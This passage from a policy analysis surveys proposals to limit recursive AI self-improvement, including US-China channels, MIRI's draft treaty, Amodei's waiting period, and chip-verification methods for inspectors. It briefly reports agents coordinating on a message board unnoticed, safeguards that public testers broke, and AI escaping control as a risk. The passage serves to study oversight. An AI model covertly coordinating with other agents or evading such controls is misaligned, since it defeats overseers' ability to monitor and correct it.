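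The American plan was partly similar. On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue would then cover how to recognize a danger and protect against it, not just its existence.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its planned session. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those were. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve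 humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for closer communication on AI safety but mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Five days later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next session was due in November.

A working channel between rivals would be valuable even if it carried little information. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick message saying that nobody had ordered the attack might prevent retaliation. The message would not need to explain how the agent worked. But the recipient would have to believe it, and a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message.

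Trust was limited on both sides. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent defended the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. The leaders planned to meet again in mid-December.

### Wider channels

On November 9, a broader group of six governments, ten companies and several civil-society organizations signed a declaration in Paris intended to make safety testing easier to share. The text, published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included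 Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, though others could still join.

They also promised a public repository, which could hold testing tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and instructions for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It would be a good place to share ways of recognising danger, especially with countries that cannot afford their own evaluators. But it would exclude the most sensitive findings, which may include the most useful warnings, and models could learn from anything it published. Tests that stop working once they are public will need a separate, private arrangement.

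The declaration gives a possible role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the network of government AI institutes that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have run joint tests to see whether different countries get comparable results from the same model. Evaluators who already work together could probably share more with each other than they would publish. The founding members included the United States and Britain but not China.

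The main channel among companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Engineers can explain a problem to each other faster than two governments can agree on wording. However, the Forum's members are competitors, and its founders are all American companies.

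| Channel | Existence | Recognition | Protection | Production | Design routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Yes, for serious incidents | Not specified | Not specified | No stated role | No stated role |
| US-China dialogue | Yes | Yes, if they exchange testing methods | Yes, in general terms | No stated role | Possible, but not on the announced agenda |
| Paris repository | Non-sensitive findings only | Yes | Some risk-management methods | Unsuitable because it is public | Possible only through published findings |
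| Network of government institutes | Yes | Yes, its main strength | Some | No stated role | No separate system |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible for software flaws | Only where a design creates a capability of concern |

Some leaders of AI companies want news of incidents shared more widely. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed a global alert system to the Security Council, after smaller agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and that Altman called for fast, shared incident reports. Neither proposal is specifically a way to report dangerous designs before they cause an incident.

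In late May, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board, but the warning was missed. Nobody outside the company had come to harm, so the observation would probably not have counted as a serious incident between governments. It was also not a formal test result for a public repository. The Forum could have shared it, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised the agents' behaviour as a capability of concern.

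## What would an agreement to limit self-improvement require?

A warning about a dangerous design does little good if the recipient builds it anyway. To prevent that, rivals would have to agree on a limit, and each would need reason to believe that the others were keeping to it. Governments tried to negotiate such an agreement for atomic energy in 1946. They failed, but the issues they disputed, including ownership, inspection and vetoes, arise again in current proposals for AI.

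### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee how countries could control atomic energy together. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, rejected the idea of banning bombs and sending inspectors to look for them. A reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess what each government meant to do with its plants.

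Lilienthal's group proposed that an international agency own or run everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Individual countries would keep safer work, such as medical research with radioactive substances. A country that built its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave. The agency would also spread its plants around the world. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would alert other countries, which would still have plants on theirs.

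The agency would do its own research, even on explosives. The group thought that only people at the forefront of the field could recognise a new danger, such as an easier way to make bomb material, in time to control it. They also doubted that good scientists would take a job that was only police work. Both points apply to AI. For example, an inspector who last trained a model three years ago might not recognise a dangerous design.

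The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with stricter terms. Violators would face swift punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on bombs first and controls afterwards, and refused to give up the veto. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

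In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe attribute much of the failure to mistrust between the two governments. Each side's timetable required the other to take the first big risk. Inspectors would also have seen much that Stalin wanted to hide, including a Soviet bomb project. Still, a frightening technology can briefly make radical agreements possible. Officials in Washington had seriously considered handing a decisive weapon to an international agency, which would have seemed absurd a year earlier.

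Carl Shulman applied this kind of thinking to AI in a 2009 paper, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*. An ordinary weapon mainly threatens its owner's enemies, but a self-improving AI might also escape its builder's control. So even a state that expects to win the race has a reason to negotiate, if it believes this danger is real.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from MIRI, the research institute that favours a worldwide halt. Its fifteen articles are written for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, so the draft treats any unauthorized work above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.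 Lilienthal's group took the same approach when they made the plant itself the violation.

The limits on training depend on the amount of compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
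| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

These limits would require new models to be trained with less computation than the most advanced existing ones. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24. People could keep using those models, partly because many have public weights that nobody could recall. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training.

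The articles on chips make the training limits enforceable. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at half their maximum speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second and would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore train a modest model but would struggle to train a banned one.

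Companies would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them, as long as inspectors could distinguish running a model from training a new one. Member countries could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement, which would give governments a practical reason to join.

Limits on computing power alone would weaken as algorithms improved, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training a model across many scattered computers, and better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. An international technical body could also allow some projects above the compute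 limits, for example in medicine, self-driving cars or safety testing. This exception is sensible, but a large enough medical model might also be good at many other things.

The draft formally covers self-improvement, because a model that worked out better ways to train its successor would be doing prohibited research, but this is now its most outdated part. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running, and concentrated on preventing new training. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people used existing models, and that this would require more intrusive inspections. A year later, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research. If countries signed the draft today, inspectors would need to know whether a data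 centre was using such models to answer customers or to design a training method.

### Who enforces it, and against whom?

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only if both agreed, so either could block a surprise inspection on its own territory or a ruling that it had cheated. Baruch had tried to abolish this kind of veto. Keeping the veto makes the agreement easier for both countries to sign, but it makes the council weakest against the two countries best able to break the rules.

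Under the draft agreement, each member would rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the threat of acting alone. A country accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If diplomacy and sanctions fail, or there is no time for them, any member may take "Protective Actions" against a project if it has credible evidence that the project is dangerous. These actions range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to air strikes, and they can target countries that never joined. The attacker would have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

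Announcing these things in advance would reduce one weakness of deterrence by secret sabotage by making an attack harder to mistake for the start of a wider war. But a nuclear-armed country that had just lost its data centres might disregard the announcement, and a country that had never joined the agreement would have made no promise about retaliation.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, the world would lose some benefits of AI, and governments could misuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

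One proposal is to reach an agreement to limit self-improvement in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, then set up secure channels and notify each other before large training runs, and only later accept binding limits. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 would be an early part of this process, although neither has promised to give notice of its training runs.

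### Plan A and a pause at home

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a rival proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a deal, pause frontier development, and later restart it at a controlled pace. Plan A puts the international deal before any serious domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written soon afterwards by members of the same group, concluded that in reality it might be better to start with domestic regulation.

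If the United States slowed its own AI development first, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less to copy. Some of them train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and some may steal algorithms or weights. Lifland and colleagues do not think this fully protects the American lead, since China can also make progress without copying, but each month of American restraint would shorten that lead by less than a month.

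Eli Lifland has since set out a more definite order of preferred events in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or something like MIRI's agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down by other means.

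Pausing research first would reverse the American position of 1946, when the United States refused to give up its nuclear advantage until controls were in place. Going first is less dangerous with AI than it would have been with bombs, because a country that pauses research keeps its chips, researchers and best models, and can start again. The country would still lose some of its lead during the talks, and a rival that knew this could drag them out.

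### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejects a pause but wants AI development to slow down. In September, he proposed that companies first accept outside evaluators with access close to an employee's. Democratic governments would then help companies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally seek a deal with authoritarian governments, covering only what each side could verify. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling capable agents. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the danger.

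In November, Amodei followed this with five principles for an American law:

- companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models
- evaluators work inside every frontier company
- a speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement
- the frontier as a whole advances at a controlled pace

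The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a defined procedure rather than issue a secret directive like the one Anthropic received in June. States could pass stricter laws, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both of those provisions, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate.

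The most original part is the speed limit, which would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after the company first had it. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Companies have used AI for small parts of their research for years, so a law that tried to define exactly when this becomes self-improvement would invite long disputes, as Khanna's proposed ban might. A waiting period avoids much of this because it depends mainly on the model's age rather than on how much of the research it does.

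How much would a wait slow things down? Take the simple model of the feedback loop with r = 1, in which software doubles at a steady rate. Let D be the doubling time without a wait, w the length of the wait, and T the doubling time with it. The AI doing the research is always w behind the newest model, which makes it weaker by a factor of 2^(w/T), and the research takes longer by the same factor:

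T = D × 2^(w/T)

| Doubling time without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.3 months | 7.8 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.0 months | 2.4 months |

A 60-day wait slows progress by about a sixth if software doubles every six months, and by half if it doubles every month. A waiting period therefore restrains developers most when AI is improving fastest, which is when supervisors have the least time. These estimates assume that AI does all the research and that the wait covers every improvement, however small, so they probably overstate the effect today.

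Lifland's group used a much more detailed forecasting model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very wide ranges. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment, which it may extend. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout, it would postpone the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) links the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to investor pressure. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier.

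The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, and less if progress continues during the waits. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too.

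Anthropic also postponed the main stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their security and behaviour. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The delay may well be substantial for Anthropic's sales, but its researchers keep developing new methods in the meantime. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Delaying one training run is very different from setting a rule about who does the research, even if the delay lasts longer.

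Constantin reports that the company is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. A day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Companies could get around a waiting period that applied only to "significantly" better models by making many small updates. SB 27, the Californian bill that would cap research compute, would address this by restarting the wait each time a company changed a frontier model's weights, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). During the wait, the company could sell access to the model, test it, train it further or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Both the waiting period and the cap would take effect in April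 2027. The paper's authors, who support the bill, have advised one of its sponsors.

### Could the leader hold back alone?

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard has suggested that the company with the best model refrain from using it for AI research. This would require no law or treaty, and nobody else would have to do anything.

This would slow the part of the feedback loop that matters most for concentration of power, where a leader uses its lead to get further ahead. The leader might also lose less than it expects, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader that waits for its rival to catch up. But their example has just two companies, and a real leader would have several rivals ready to overtake it.

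Howard's rule does much less to limit the pace of the whole field. The second-best company could use its own best model freely until it took the lead, when the obligation would pass to it. If it then ignored the rule, the rule would only have replaced a cautious leader with a reckless one. The companies also keep their strongest models secret, so the leader may not know it is ahead. Howard's proposal could take effect immediately, but it works only if every company that takes the lead is willing to follow it.

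| Proposal | What it limits | Who must join | What triggers the limit | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National control of dangerous atomic work | All major powers | The agreement, carried out in stages | Nothing planned |
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs, chip clusters and research on general AI | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | A run, cluster or project above the limits | Years of success in safety research, among other conditions |
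| Plan A | Frontier development | The United States and China | A deal between them | A controlled restart |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a new model to improve later ones | US frontier developers | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Anthropic's experiment | The same use | Anthropic | A model that advances the frontier | 14 days |
| SB 27 | The same use, plus research compute | The largest developers | Any change to a frontier model's weights | A set period for each model |
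| Howard's proposal | Use of the best model for AI research | The leading company | Taking the lead | Losing it |

### When would the limits end?

A government is more likely to accept limits if it knows how they might end, but treaties offer few examples. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them named a condition that would show its purpose was complete and end the whole treaty. Their provisions on ending mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

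Finke considered an agreement in which China and the members of NATO would cap training compute and raise the cap when some condition is met. He judged seven types of condition by whether they would track the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone could tell they had been met (verifiability), how much freedom they left to governments (sovereignty), and whether similar ones had worked before (precedent). He gave the most weight to accuracy, then sovereignty.

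| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
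| A condition that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to check, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. An absence of incidents would be weak evidence that the limits could safely be lifted, because later models may be unsafe even if those built under the limits are safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. A global project might be easy to recognise, but if a particular country had to take part, that country could keep the limits in place by refusing.

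People care most about progress in safety as a condition for lifting a treaty's limits, but it is also the hardest condition to specify. Finke describes a test of whether a model's safeguards could stop people from getting harmful answers. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If passing the first test had been the treaty's condition, governments would have lifted the limits too early.

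Finke proposes postponing the decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organization worked out conditions covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also began with a promise to study the problem, but it set no binding limits on emissions in the meantime.

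The weakness is that a country that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension, and the limits would end after five years. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay in place when the parties disagree, which guards against lifting them too soon but lets either the United States or China block their removal indefinitely. Neither arrangement makes the end of the agreement depend only on whether AI has become safe.

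The proposals also differ on early withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outside country suddenly began to catch up, members would have time to respond before it could train a competing model. MIRI's agreement, by Scher and colleagues, requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, the country could not legally rejoin the AI race and would remain a possible target of Protective Actions.

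North Korea's experience suggests that such terms would be hard to enforce. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 without having to give up its reactors first. Many other members refused to recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a bomb three years later despite the pressure. A country with its own chip factories would be much harder to disarm as it left.

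### Pausing or pacing

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it would delay AI's benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

Lifland argues that Amodei's plan could work if researchers were a year or two from knowing how to control superintelligence, but thinks they are many years away, even with AI doing much of the safety research. American companies cannot slow down on their own for that long without losing their lead, which Scher and colleagues put at around six months and Finke at around seven. A domestic slowdown would therefore use up the lead before the safety problem was solved, and only an agreement with China could provide the remaining time.

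Much of the dispute depends on how hard AI will be to control, which nobody knows. If Amodei is right about that, a few months' delay would help a great deal if used carefully, and a long pause would needlessly set medical progress back by years. If Lifland is right, Amodei's measures would make the outcome only slightly less dangerous. Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is weaker, because the main obstacle is that governments and companies do not want one, and as the head of a leading company he has some influence over that. But he has good reason to doubt that China would join, or that others would trust it to comply.

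Lifland and Amodei agree on more than is apparent from their essays. Lifland supports Amodei's rules on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, and both want the government to be able to block dangerous projects inside a company. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies devote to AI research than wait until a model reaches some threshold without adequate safeguards. These steps would also help a country prepare for a treaty, because if it cannot inspect its own companies, it has little to show foreign inspectors.

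### Who is asking for an agreement?

Public demand for limits has grown quickly. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. In September 2026 a group of leaders issued the Call for Control. AI Safety Connect, which organizes meetings on AI safety around diplomatic summits, has published a statement specifically on recursive self-improvement. Finke finds that the available polls suggest support for limits in the United States and Britain, but there is little data from most other countries.

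Some of the demand comes from the people building the technology, including the employees who signed the July statement on pacing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they favoured a slower pace but doubted an international agreement was feasible.

Chinese observers may doubt the motives behind such calls. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's position as a public call for a global pause and as part of the company's longer effort to build influence on policy. It also judges that the response from the public and the industry fell short of Anthropic's hopes. If Chinese officials read American proposals the same way, an offer from a company will persuade them less than one from the US government.

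Appeals and open letters are not binding, and an agreement most needs the signatures of the United States and China. Their governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but neither has agreed to limit model training or the use of AI to build its successors.

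## Can inspectors verify what computing hardware is used for?

If the United States and China agreed on a limit, neither could yet check that the other was complying. When Anthropic proposed a verifiable pause in June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that companies could not confirm that their rivals had stopped. Most plans for verification start with chips because they are easier to track than algorithms, which fit on a memory stick. Chips are expensive, come from only a few factories, and need a lot of electricity when thousands of them work together.

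Inspectors would have to find out where a country's chips are, what they are computing, and whether the country has undeclared ones. A government could cheat by defeating any one of these checks.

| Method | What it shows | What it could give away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and supply-chain records | Who owns each chip and where it is | Size and location of data centres | Could start now, but many older chips are hard to trace |
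| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Very little | Work now for big sites |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has and whether they are on | Equipment, layout and possibly more | Works now if inspectors can get in |
| Recomputed training records | How a company trained a declared model | Weights, data and methods, unless protected | Needs more research and secure places to do it |
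| Sensors and network taps around chips | Undeclared work on known chips | Traffic and patterns of use | Demonstrations possible soon; wide use years away |
| Meters and security features inside chips | Each chip's work in detail | Potentially everything on the chip | About 5 to 8 years from widespread use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possibly any violation | Whatever the person knows | Work now, but nobody knows how reliably |

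### Where the chips are

A registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip, and inspectors would check a random sample. New chips would be fairly easy to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre.

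Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI had located the data centres for 15% of them, although it looked only for the largest sites.

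*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can spread one training run across many sites. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

Later, chips might prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is close to the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

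A rival could use a registry to choose targets for an attack, but this risk might not rule a registry out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### What the chips are computing

Much of the later work on this question builds on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Shavit's scheme works as follows:

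1. At random moments, software built into a chip copies the part of the model in its memory to storage and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint, because even a tiny change in the data produces a different one.
2. The company keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
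4. For each hash, the company has to produce the matching training record. The inspectors recompute parts of the run to see whether it really leads to those weights, and then check whether it broke any rules.

The random timing stops a company from swapping in a harmless model just before the chip makes a copy. Inspectors recompute only parts of a run because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original. They cannot expect an exact match, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on the same type of hardware. That leaves some room for forgery, and Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to need extra tests for fake records.

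A more basic problem is that chips used to train AI can also model the climate or design drugs. Shavit had no reliable way to tell this work from AI training and would have exempted some chips at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. However, nobody has systematically tested it on companies that disguise their work.

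Power meters can also help inspectors account for a data centre's work. If a company's chips used much more electricity than its declared work should have needed, they were probably doing something else as well. This method reveals little about the company's models, but it is imprecise, so a small forbidden project could fall within the margin of error. Reducing that margin might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

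Another option is to make large training runs difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but their connection to other groups would be too slow for the constant updates that chips exchange when training a model together, though still fast enough to send text to users. Inspectors would need to check the cables and equipment but not the company's code. This is one of the more practical ideas because it needs only small changes to existing technology.

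### A device that records only fingerprints

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre without showing it to the inspectors. A device on the cables hashes each piece of data and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the company keeps the data. The inspectors can later choose some hashes and demand the matching data, which a secure facility examines on their behalf.

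Inspectors would need to check only a small sample. If a company had misreported one record in a thousand, inspectors who checked 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3200). The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the data centre handles.

The two sides would not need to trust the same processor. An optical splitter sends the company a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so the company can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes. The device also changes the timing of messages and overwrites spare fields in them, because a company could use either to smuggle information out.

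Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of forbidden training out through the monitored cables, but it would not prevent the training itself. Guards or cameras would still be needed to stop someone from carrying the results out on a disk.

### Why not put the inspector inside the chip?

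A meter inside a chip could count the operations it performs, and a more elaborate security feature could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for this kind of measurement, but Ansari notes that engineers designed them to find faults, not to stop a government from altering the counts.

The main difficulty is that the inspected country would hold the chips for years and could experiment on them. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official security rating. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws after making the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

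Some proposals would enable chips to block forbidden computations, which would enforce an agreement as well as verify it. But a rival might then find a way to shut down a country's entire AI industry. Pakistani officials had a similar fear about American nuclear locks, which they worried might contain a hidden kill switch. Requiring several countries to approve each shutdown would reduce this danger, if the chips were secure enough that no one could shut them down without that approval.

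Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for treaties were generally the least developed. He argues that the chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard when they put seals on equipment.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors combined with recomputed records, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, but none is reliable enough yet.

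Several layers of verification are better than one. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5^3). But the layers have to cover every way of cheating. If inspectors had a 95% chance of spotting a forbidden run in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a rational cheater would use a hidden one, and the chance of detection would be 30%.

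The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Governments could let inspectors regularly meet AI staff in person, show them some of their employer's declarations, and reward anyone who exposed a lie. A forbidden project would have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and a Google DeepMind paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Staff could also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, such as secretly changing a chip's design.

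A government could instead choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. As AI takes over more research, such a team could do more, and inspectors would have fewer people to interview. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could remove that training but would then be another potential witness.

### How the size of the limit changes the task

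Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but real training runs don't use it perfectly, so assume that it does 4 × 10^14 useful ones. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the number of chip-days needed is

D = 10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 290,000

or about 3,200 chips for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 4.5 megawatts.

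Shavit also worked out how many declared chips inspectors would have to check. Suppose each chip saves a copy of its memory every ten days on average, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. If there are C chips in total, Shavit's formula simplifies to

Chips checked per year ≈ 885 × C / D

A smaller training run leaves evidence on fewer chips, so inspectors have to check more chips to find it. The table is based on 20 million chips and Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 a year.

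| Limit in operations | Chips for 90 days | Power | Could satellites find an undeclared site? | Declared chips to check per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | Very likely | 610 | 1 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | Probably, unless someone disguised it | 6,100 | 6 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Doubtful | 61,000 | 61 |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | Very unlikely | 610,000 | 610 |
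| 10^23 | 32 | 45 kW | No | 6.1 million | 6,100 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. An agency of that size could check declared chips for runs of 10^25 operations, but a limit of 10^24 would require about twice as many inspectors. Shavit's own estimate for 10^25 differs, at 232 inspectors, mainly because he assumed faster chips and therefore fewer chips per run. The formula behind these estimates strictly applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a copy from the first half of such a run looks like one from a legal run.

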